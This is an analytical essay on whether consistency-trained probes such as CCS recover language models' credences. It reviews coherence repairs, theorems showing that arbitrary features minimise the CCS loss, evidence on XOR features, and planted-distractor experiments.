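Numbers can be made coherent without using a model's activations. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.3, as CCS does for its final answer, gives 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.82 and 0.18. All three results are coherent, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer one over the others.

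Hess and Levine show that a repair of this kind exists for any list of events. They measure how far each replacement credence is from the original and add up the distances over the events. The measure must be zero only when the two credences are equal, and it must be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. Their first theorem is that exactly one coherent list is then nearest to the original, as long as some coherent list is a finite distance away. It is unique because a mixture of two coherent lists is also coherent, so if two lists were tied for nearest, the list halfway between them would be nearer still. The nearest list is the original one only if the original was already coherent.

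Which coherent list of credences is nearest to the original depends on the measure of distance. In one of their examples, exactly one of three events will happen, and the original credences are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99, which add up to 1.69. They compare the binary KL divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where q is the original credence and p its replacement, with the same formula after swapping p and q. The table also includes the result of dividing each credence by the sum.

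| Method | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credences | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Division by the sum | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Nearest list, binary KL divergence | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Nearest list, with p and q swapped | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The second event's credence is 0.11, 0.30 or 0.36, depending on a choice the analyst made after seeing the numbers.

Moving to the nearest coherent list also improves accuracy, so it is easy to mistake the result for a discovery. Forecasters measure accuracy with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a person expects to minimise by announcing what they believe. The best known is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 from announcing 0.65.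 The absolute difference isn't proper, because announcing 0.65 would lower that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent forecast has such an alternative. The proof represents each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are zeros and ones, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those points. If a forecast lies outside this set, its projection onto the set is closer to every outcome.

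Under the squared penalty, if the statement is true, the forecast (0.9, 0.3) has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the averaged forecast (0.8, 0.2) has 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the statement is false, the penalties are 1.30 and 1.28. The averaged forecast is better by 0.02 either way, which is half the square of 0.2, the amount by which the original numbers' sum exceeds 1. Making a forecast coherent doesn't always lower its penalty, though. Dividing the original numbers by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25), which has a penalty of 0.125 when the statement is true, compared with 0.10 for the original.

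The result doesn't depend on the squared penalty. Predd and colleagues assumed that the score is continuous and additive over events, and later work dropped additivity. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition is optimal.

A drop in squared error after a method makes a probe's probabilities coherent doesn't show that the method found the model's credences, because averaging a random probe's paired outputs would also lower their squared error.

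### Recovering dice probabilities from activations

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried to extract coherent probabilities from activations for events whose probabilities are easy to calculate. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, questions such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?" and, in a separate prompt, asked for the probability of rolling any other number. Gemma's two answers often failed to sum to 1. This could be costly in practice, because a trader who assigns a probability of 0.6 to a price rising and 0.6 to the same price falling will accept bets that lose money either way.

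Their method uses a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks. The encoder compresses each activation into ten numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the activation from them. A penalty keeps the latent variables close to a normal distribution centred on zero. Zhu and colleagues alternated this training with steps in which they flipped the sign of the first latent variable, kept the other nine, and trained the networks to produce the activation of the complementary question. Complementary events have opposite log-odds, so if flipping the sign of one number turns an event into its complement, that number behaves like log-odds. They therefore passed the first latent variable through a sigmoid and called the output the recovered probability.

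Some of the coherence is true by definition, because the sigmoids of z and −z sum to 1 for any number z. The experiment tests whether the encoder gives opposite values when it processes the activations of an event and its complement separately. The penalty may also increase coherence, because it pulls the first latent variable towards zero and so the recovered probability towards 0.5. Coherence is easy there, as with Schouten and Bloem's lazy probe. Zhu and colleagues set the penalty to five times its usual strength and note that a stronger one enforces the constraint more strictly.

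The training set had 1,728 questions, each with its complement, about 30 kinds of roll, such as three rolls of a 5-sided die. The 480 test questions covered four new kinds: six rolls of a 6-sided die, four of a 10-sided die, three of a 12-sided die and two of a 16-sided die. The activations came from the last token in the final layer, and the autoencoder was given neither the true probabilities nor Gemma's answers. Incoherence in the table is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for a question and its complement. Each cell gives the training result, then the test result.

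| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma | 0.130 / 0.137 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.060 / 0.093 |
| Stated, divided by their sum | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.065 / 0.101 |
| Recovered by the autoencoder | 0.023 / 0.038 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.059 / 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the sign flip | 0.295 / 0.346 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.075 / 0.114 |
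| Linear probe trained on the truth | 0.001 / 0.854 | 1.00 / −0.13 | under 0.0001 / 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones on dice the autoencoder hadn't been trained on, so the encoder must have learned something that carries over to new dice. But dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum made them more coherent still. Division should produce perfect coherence, and the remaining incoherence of 0.002 is what a single failed pair out of 480 would cause, probably one where Gemma gave 0 to both events. Zhu and colleagues describe the recovered and divided probabilities as statistically indistinguishable in coherence, but their own 95% intervals don't overlap (0.031 to 0.045 for the recovered probabilities, −0.002 to 0.006 for the divided ones), so division was clearly better.

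On the test set, the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. Their correlations with the truth were almost identical, and the difference in squared error was not statistically significant. Averaging each stated probability with one minus its partner would have done better, because this lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the average squared incoherence, whatever the true probabilities are. Based on the published figures, it would have reduced the stated probabilities' error on the test set from 0.093 to 0.088 or less, without using any activations.

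The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90. That isn't surprising, since Gemma computes its next token from the final-layer activation at the last position, so this activation should already reflect the number it is about to give. The autoencoder may largely be recovering the answer Gemma was going to state anyway.

A different way of asking worked better than either. In an exploratory test, Zhu and colleagues put an event and its complement in the same prompt and let Gemma reason before answering. Incoherence on the test events fell to almost zero, the correlation with the truth rose to 0.81 and the squared error fell to 0.07. Gemma can evidently produce better probabilities than those the autoencoder recovered, but it may work them out while reasoning rather than already have them when it reads the question.

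### What the sign flip and the linear probe contribute

The sign-flipping step added a lot of coherence but hardly any information about the dice. Zhu and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks that step, with the same settings on the same activations. None of its latent variables had a clear relationship between events and their complements, so they used the one with the strongest negative correlation, which was only −0.31. On the test set, the ordinary autoencoder's incoherence was 0.346, nine times that of the full method, but its correlation with the truth was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the full method. The full method had a lower squared error (0.101 against 0.114), but averaging the ordinary autoencoder's paired outputs would have reduced its error to 0.084 or less.

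The other nine latent variables of the full method were related to recognisable properties of the questions. One was related to the number of rolls, another to whether the question was about a sum, and a third to whether it said "less than", "equal to" or "greater than". The first latent variable was most closely related to the true probability. The training produced the negative relationship between its values for events and their complements, but it did not produce the relationship with the true probability. That second relationship is the best evidence that the method found something relevant in the final layer.

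The counting argument applies to the supervised linear probe that Zhu and colleagues trained to predict the log-odds of the true probabilities. Its accuracy and coherence were almost perfect on the training events. Each Gemma-2-9b activation has 3,584 numbers, and the training set had at most 3,456 activations, including every complement. With fewer equations than weights, the probe could generally have fitted any other labels just as well, including the true probabilities in shuffled order. A CCS probe on the same activations could have fitted any coherent credences whose log-odds averaged zero on each half.

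On the test events, the same probe had an incoherence of 0.854 out of a maximum of 1. Its squared error was 0.465, much worse than always answering 0.5, which never gives an error above 0.25. A likely reason is that the activations for an event and its complement were nearly parallel in the final layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). To give such similar activations opposite log-odds, the probe has to put large weights on tiny differences. On unfamiliar dice, those weights probably pushed both outputs of a pair to the same extreme. A version that predicted the probabilities directly also fitted the training events and failed on the test events. These results show that near-perfect coherence in training can disappear on new events. Neither failure shows that the final layer lacks the information, since a penalty on large weights might have helped and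 the test dice were unlike the training dice.

### Coherent at every layer

Zhu and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on earlier layers of Gemma, where coherence and accuracy diverged on the training events.

| Layer | Incoherence | Correlation with stated probabilities | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (final) | 0.023 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 37 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 29 | 0.021 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
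| 25 | 0.034 | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| 19 | 0.020 | −0.87 | −0.79 |
| 10 | 0.014 | −0.45 | −0.47 |

The most coherent probabilities came from layer 10, where they were least related to the truth. At layer 25 and earlier, the recovered probabilities were also inverted, so likely events received low probabilities. The method can't prevent this, because reversing the sign of the first latent variable in both the encoder and the decoder leaves the training loss unchanged. CCS has the same problem. Judged by coherence alone, the inverted probabilities from layer 19 would look slightly better than those from the final layer.

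The probabilities recovered at layer 37 were closer to the truth than to Gemma's answers, and closer to the truth than those from any other layer. If this held on new events, it would suggest that Gemma carries better probabilities a few layers before the output than the ones it states. But these were training events, and choosing layer 37 required knowing the true probabilities.

The results were weaker on Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a smaller model from Meta, where Zhu and colleagues again used the training events. Incoherence fell from 0.24 for Llama's stated probabilities to 0.07 for the recovered ones. However, the correlation with the truth went from 0.67 to 0.65, and the squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113, a statistically significant increase. The correlation between the recovered and stated probabilities was only 0.56, so the autoencoder had found something other than Llama's stated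 answer, about equally correlated with the truth but with partly different errors.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that critical information might be lost when a model puts a probability into words, and that language models have hidden abilities that other techniques can unlock. The final-layer results only weakly support this, because there the method changed the coherence of Gemma's probabilities but barely changed their accuracy. Layer 37 and the low correlation in Llama are better reasons to take the idea seriously. Zhu and colleagues suggest editing the activations along the recovered variable as a natural next step, which would help show whether the model uses that variable when it states a probability.

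## Which features satisfy the negation-consistency objective?

Counting a probe's weights shows how many sets of answers it can fit to its training pairs, but not what it can track on new ones. To stay coherent on new pairs, a probe has to rely on something the activations carry for every question, and truth is only one candidate. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions does equally well on the CCS loss. Their proofs allow the probe to be any function, though, and a linear probe is far more limited. The properties a linear probe can use depend on how the model's activations combine the question with the answer word, and researchers have disagreed about that.

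### Two theorems

The first theorem applies to any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as the right answer, a coin toss or whether the question contains the letter k. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h on the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h on the "No" text has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and reports h as its answer.

The proof substitutes h for p⁺ and 1 − h for p⁻. The consistency term is then (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller output is 0 and so is the confidence term. The reported probability, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is (h + h)/2 = h. When Filan interviewed Varma, he gave the example of a probe that could score the "Yes" and "No" texts for "Are cats mammals?" as if the question were "Is Tony Abbott the current prime minister of Australia?" and get the same loss.

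A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach the one in the first theorem. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Given a probe p and any other set of answers g, we can build a new probe that matches p on questions where p agrees with g. Where p disagrees, the new probe outputs 1 − p⁺ in place of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in place of p⁻. It answers every question according to g and has the same loss as p.

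To prove this, consider a pair whose outputs have changed. The quantity inside the consistency term goes from p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 to 1 − p⁺ − p⁻, which has the same square. The confidence term here is Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the change only reorders those four numbers. A reported probability of r becomes 1 − r, so the answer flips. (The published proof overlooks the case where r is exactly 0.5 and nothing flips, but this hardly matters.)

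The original loss of Burns and colleagues favours outputs near 0, so under it the second theorem holds only for coherent pairs, where the change just swaps the two outputs. For the same reason, a probe forced to give every text the same output would minimise this loss with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The table applies both theorems to four questions, using a coin toss as the arbitrary rule. The ordinary probe's outputs are invented. Each pair of numbers is (p⁺, p⁻), and the last column gives the ordinary probe's symmetric loss, which the change does not affect.

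| Question | Right answer | Coin | Probe built from the coin | Ordinary probe | Ordinary probe changed to follow the coin | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | Yes | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.02 |
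| Is the moon made of cheese? | No | No | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.08 |

The ordinary probe gets all four questions right and the changed probe gets two right, but their average loss is the same. The probe built from the coin also gets two right, and its loss is zero.

Both theorems depend on the loss being a sum over pairs, with no term that links one question to another. Each pair can be flipped without affecting the rest, so four questions have 16 equally good sets of answers and a thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Only the probe's limited form, the activations or the training procedure could favour the right set.

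Farquhar and colleagues prove that optimal probes exist for arbitrary features. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. They add that the probe training finds could depend on the prompt, the optimiser or the model, and that nobody has a robust argument that any of these leads to knowledge. I read the theorems as removing one argument for CCS, that its loss alone picks out truth.

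### What a linear probe can use

Suppose that every activation is a sum of a few fixed vectors, some of which carry a sign that depends on the text. Let s be +1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No". Let t be +1 if the right answer to the question is yes and −1 if it is no. Let h be +1 or −1 according to some irrelevant property, such as whether the question mentions an animal. The activation is then

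m + s·a + h·b + s·h·c + s·t·d

The vector m is common to all the texts, a marks the answer word and b marks the irrelevant property. The product s·t is +1 exactly when the text is true, so d is the direction of truth. The product s·h is +1 when the answer word matches the property ("Yes" after a question about an animal, "No" after any other question), so c is the direction of that match. Real activations contain much more, including quirks of individual questions that a probe with many weights can exploit, but these five terms are enough to show what the objective rewards.

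The first step of CCS is to normalise. If h and t are each +1 for half of the questions and −1 for the other half, their terms cancel in the averages, so the average "Yes" activation is m + a and the average "No" activation is m − a. Subtracting them leaves:

- "Yes" texts: h·b + h·c + t·d
- "No" texts: h·b − h·c − t·d

Normalisation has removed only m and a. A linear probe takes the dot product of its weights with the normalised activations and adds a constant k. If B, C and D are the dot products of the weights with b, c and d, the log-odds are k + hB + hC + tD for the "Yes" text and k + hB − hC − tD for the "No" text. The two outputs are coherent only if these log-odds add up to zero, so k + hB must be zero whether h is +1 or −1, which means k and B must both be zero.

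A probe that reads the irrelevant property through b therefore fails. With B = 2.2 and the other terms at zero, it gives 0.9 to both halves of a pair about an animal and 0.1 to both halves of any other pair. The consistency term is 0.64 in both cases.

A coherent probe has log-odds of hC + tD on the "Yes" text and the opposite on the "No" text. If D is larger than C in absolute value, the probe answers every question correctly when D is positive and wrongly when D is negative. If C is larger, its answers follow the irrelevant property. In both cases the loss approaches zero as the weights grow, so the objective doesn't distinguish them.

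But training stops with finite weights, so the lengths of c and d matter. Suppose c has length 3, d has length 1, and they are at right angles. A probe with weights of length 1 along c outputs 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002. Weights of the same length along d give 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of about 0.07. If the property is unrelated to the right answers, mixing the two directions doesn't help, because the probe loses more confidence where they disagree than it gains where they agree.

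Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the preference for long vectors by expanding the variance of the difference between the two normalised halves of a pair. If X and Y are the positions of the halves along some direction, this variance is E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY). The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term increases the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the probe consistent. So directions along which the two halves differ a lot tend to have a low CCS loss. The variance is zero along b, and along c or d it is four times the squared length of the vector.

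A linear probe therefore can't use every "arbitrary feature" that the theorems cover. The activations must represent both the feature and its combination with the answer word, and they must carry the combination along a direction that isn't a multiple of b. The probe can't form this combination from a and b, because its log-odds would have to be positive when s and h are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. For a weighted sum, the log-odds in the two cases where s and h match add up to the same total as in the two cases where they differ, and that total can't be both positive and negative.

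Whether a text is true also depends on the question and the answer word together, so CCS can find truth only if the model has already combined them. Varma makes this point in the interview with Filan, and prefers to call such combinations entanglements. The model reads a statement and then a claim that the statement is true or false, and its computation involves both.

### Removing the unwanted combination

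Stronger normalisation of the whole dataset can't solve the problem in general, because removing every combination with the answer word also removes truth. Laurito and colleagues normalise more selectively. They average the two halves of each pair, which cancels every term containing s and leaves m + h·b. Then they group similar averages and normalise within each group. In a group where h is always +1, the average "Yes" activation is m + a + b + c, so subtracting it removes c as well and leaves only t·d.

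They tested this on film reviews with one of two random words added to the end of each text. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, CCS classified 53% of the reviews correctly with ordinary normalisation and 77% with theirs, while a supervised probe reached 94%. They normalised the test set in the ordinary way, so the gain came from a better direction. This is good evidence that something like the c term had misled the probes. The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the right answer. If a model works out the answer before it reaches the answer word, the groups may separate examples by their right answer, and normalising within each group would then remove information about truth too.

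Laurito and colleagues' expression for the difference between the halves also contains a term that combines truth with the irrelevant feature. Studies of negation suggest that such terms exist. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and along another when negated, and it describes this with a general truth direction and a second one that depends on polarity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes its own versions of these two directions by adding and subtracting the affirmative and negated directions. If contrast pairs have the same structure, a probe along the second direction would be perfectly coherent while being right about every affirmative question and wrong about every negated one. The combination isn't universal, though. According to *Truth is Universal*, models sometimes treat a statement, such as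 a comparison of two numbers, as neither affirmative nor negated.

### The dispute over XOR features

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. The product s·h carries the same information, so c exists if and only if the model represents the XOR of the answer word and the irrelevant feature. Whether models do this became disputed after Farquhar and colleagues ended half of their texts with "Banana" and half with "Shed", and reported that some CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Sam Marks objected that this looked impossible because a probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both halves of a pair, so its consistency loss is high.

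The probe reads the XOR of "Banana" and the answer word rather than "Banana" itself, and averaging its two outputs in the usual way predicts whether "Banana" is present. Marks doubted that this could work after normalisation, which is supposed to remove the answer word. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that normalisation removes the answer word but not its XOR with "Banana", and that models represent the XOR linearly. He suggested they do so because a linear readout from two directions can recover at most 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two features. Adding a third direction for the XOR makes all 16 available to later layers.

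Marks (2024) thought the general version of this claim was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that "Rohin was right and I was wrong". He wrote statements about the locations of cities, each in a plain and a negated form, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), although the model has no obvious use for that fact. He then centered the plain and negated statements separately by subtracting each group's average activation, as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". After that, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR.

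A probe that detects "either feature" gets 75% on an XOR because it is right in three of the four cases, so 75% is the baseline. When Marks shuffled Llama's weights, the probes no longer beat that baseline, so the XOR comes from training and not just from having thousands of numbers in an activation. The XOR was also weakly represented. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, the presence of "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

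This probably doesn't hold for all features. With n features, there are about 2ⁿ possible XORs of two or more of them. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* proved that an activation needs roughly 2^(n/2) numbers for a linear probe to be able to read them all. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per activation, enough for about 24 features, and a language model must represent far more. So a model can represent only some XORs, perhaps those of pairs.

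Another reader tried to replicate the result on a different model with the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, no better than the baseline, though the reader had low confidence in this early result. Other commenters found that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. The Amazon review result fits a prediction from the same discussion that models combine prominent features, such as the presence of a particular word, with more things than they do subtler ones.

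Later work on toy models explains how XORs could arise without serving a purpose. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a small network with 100 yes-or-no inputs to compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. The network learned to spread each calculation over all its neurons. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, depending on how they respond to each input. One weighted sum of the four classes indicates whether both inputs are on, and another gives their XOR, which the network was not trained to compute. The XOR needs readout weights about 2.4 times as large, by the paper's figures for the four classes, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually pick out a plain feature instead. A similar readout worked even when the first layer's weights were random, which seems to conflict with Marks's result for shuffled Llama. Another commenter's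 experiment with random networks may reconcile the two, since XORs became readable only when the input repeated each feature many times.

### If such combinations are common, and if they are rare

Because XORs are faint, they interfere little with ordinary supervised probes. Marks worried that a probe trained to detect one feature, on data where a second feature never changes, might partly learn their XOR and then fail when the second feature changes. In his tests, a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements still worked on "Bob" statements, probably because the plain feature was more prominent than the XOR. CCS lacks this protection because normalisation removes the answer word and the consistency term rules out every plain feature of the question, leaving only combinations of question features with the answer word. Truth is one of these combinations, and CCS finds it only if its vector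 is longer than the others.

If combinations are common, the first theorem mostly applies to linear probes too, since a probe could use nearly any feature of the questions to give consistent answers. Common combinations would also offer another explanation for the accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported on film reviews. Marks points out that a text is more likely to be true if "great" appears in the review and "positive" in the answer. A probe could add up many such word matches and classify reviews well in a small model that has no representation of truth. Burns has suggested that researchers could list the few features that satisfy the consistency loss and pick out the model's knowledge. That plan would fail if there were one candidate for every feature the model represents. Marks wrote that he would feel better about CCS if XOR directions turned out not to matter for how probes generalise.

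If combinations are rare, a word like "Banana" could mislead a probe only in artificial datasets, and the remaining candidates are combinations that a model has some reason to compute. Some of these are still not beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test in which a character, Alice, gives her opinion of a film review. They acknowledge that a probe that seems to report her opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. Other candidates are the beliefs of someone other than the model, like the Republican's opinions in Varma's example. In his exchange with Marks, Shah considered "true according to Alice" far less strange than the XOR of "true" and "banana", because a language model has an obvious use for the first.

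## What have consistency-trained probes found when researchers could check?

A linear probe can be coherent by reading any of several combinations of question and answer word. To find out which combination it reads, researchers need to know something about the activations beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues took ordinary questions and added a feature they had chosen. Others fine-tuned models to give wrong answers when a cue was present, so a probe that only repeated the model's output would get those questions wrong.

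### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used three datasets from the original CCS study: film reviews, questions about a passage, and short encyclopedia texts to sort by topic. Their models were T5, Flan-T5 (a version of T5 that Google tuned to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In each setting they trained CCS from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

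They also tried two methods without a consistency term. Principal component analysis (PCA), taken from the original study, splits the differences between paired activations along the direction in which they vary most. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters.

In the simplest experiment, each text showed a film review and ended by describing its sentiment as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in a pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their random starts. A substantial number of them also sorted the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy, but others did not.

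The probes that separated the two words were detecting another feature in the activations. They can't have been fitting noise, because CCS uses no labels and a probe that fitted noise would have matched the randomly chosen words only about half the time. In plots of the activations, the reviews still grouped by sentiment, but less clearly than by the added word. The effect was weaker in Flan-T5. On the encyclopedia texts, PCA and k-means still found the right topics in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word.

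The next experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distraction, an expert's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her opinion of each review, positive or negative at random. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. Flan-T5 gave a similar result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

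Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may detect only a match between two words and not Alice's beliefs. The wording of the prompt suggests another possibility. If everybody copies Alice, her answer is also the most likely next word, so a probe that reads the model's next-word prediction would agree with her too. Whether the probes detect Alice's beliefs, the word match or the next-word prediction, the experiment supports the explanation that they find a feature other than the model's credences.

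The third experiment removed the word match. The task was to choose between two topics for an encyclopedia text, and Alice answered three worked examples in the prompt. In the modified version, she chose the right topic unless the text was about a company, because she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word. She gave no opinion on the final text, which was about a company in half of the prompts. On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes did well on all the other topics, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain their errors. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies, although the activations formed separate clusters for Alice's answers as well as for the topics.

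This result looks like the best evidence that CCS can find a character's opinion, but the prompt's final line weakens it. That line read "Alice says" followed by one of the two choices, so the accurate version was the one that matched what Alice would say. A probe that read the model's credence in that sentence would therefore also follow Alice. The result shows that a probe's output may not answer the researcher's question, but it doesn't show that the probe missed a belief.

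The result may also be specific to Chinchilla. On Flan-T5, accuracy stayed high on every topic. On the original T5, with or without the anti-capitalist story, the probes seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect on three other models, but CCS stayed accurate on all of them.

### Wording that changes the answer

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt instead of planting a feature in it. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the default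 prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models.

They argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter. One could reply that the instruction may change what the model works out about a question. A supervised probe can help decide between these views, because its accuracy should also change if the instruction changes how much information about truth the activations contain. Laurito and colleagues ran this comparison on Mistral-7B using CommonClaim, another dataset with many misconceptions.

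| Probe | Default wording (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (logistic regression) | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three wordings, so the right answer seems to have been about as easy to extract in each case. The wording probably changed how prominent the answer was. Laurito and colleagues instead suggest that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge itself, as when a model simulates an expert. Their table fits a change in prominence better, although the supervised probes may have used a different direction for each wording. Under either explanation, the unsupervised methods detected truth less well when another difference competed with it.

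### Removing the distraction

If a prominent feature misleads the probe, removing it should help. Cluster-norm, a method from Laurito and colleagues, normalises within groups of similar pairs. On Mistral-7B, it raised the accuracy of CCS by 24 points when the film reviews ended in planted words. It helped PCA, which has no consistency term, even more, raising its accuracy from 51% to 81%. It also improved the average accuracy of unsupervised probes across six models and four network depths.

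When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, Cluster-norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77%, compared with 85% for a supervised probe. PCA scored 68% without Cluster-norm and 69% with it. Alice's opinion misled only a few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B, so most of those near chance must have been tracking something else or nothing useful. Her opinion often did mislead the probes on other models, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

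These repairs restored much of the probes' accuracy by removing another feature, which confirms that the feature had been misleading them. They don't show that the repaired probes read a credence. Cluster-norm made no difference to the results for the three wordings, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### CCS and methods without a consistency term

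Comparisons with PCA suggest that the consistency term contributes little to CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons, who observed that PCA was roughly 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS in the original study's results. That ratio slightly overstates PCA's relative performance, because random guessing would already get half the questions right. Measured as improvement over random guessing, PCA achieved about 95% of what CCS did.

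Farquhar and colleagues then checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers. If each were right on 80% of questions and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. In every combination of model and dataset, they agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This suggests that both methods pick out the same prominent feature, but it doesn't show whether that feature is truth. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means also did as well as CCS or better at most depths, and their results varied less between random starts.

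PCA sometimes fails where CCS does not. Schouten and Bloem tested both on Llama-2-7b, once with activations from the answer word and once with those from the full stop after it. The two methods were nearly equal on most datasets when tested on the answer word, but PCA fell to chance on three datasets when tested on the full stop.

| Dataset (activations from the full stop) | CCS, median (%) | PCA, top direction (%) | PCA, best of its first five directions (%) |
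|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Locations of cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

PCA found the truth-related direction on all three datasets but ranked another one above it. The difference between two halves of a pair can vary a lot along a direction just because each half does, even if the halves don't lie on opposite sides of zero. CCS penalises such a direction. So the consistency term does little on the answer word, where the opposition between the two halves is already very prominent, but it probably matters where something else varies more than that opposition.

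Schouten and Bloem use this idea to replace the CCS loss with a problem that has an exact solution. Suppose the two halves of a pair lie at a and b along some direction. Then

(a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab

The result, 2ab, is negative when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, and it becomes more negative the further they are from zero. Halves at 3 and −3 give −18, while halves at 8 and 1 give 16. PCA would prefer the direction that gives 8 and 1, because the squared difference is 49 instead of 36. The new method adds up 2ab over all pairs and finds the direction with the most negative total. This is an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem whose solution is a list of perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that gives its strength. Another version divides (a + b)² by a² + b² instead of subtracting a² + b² from it.

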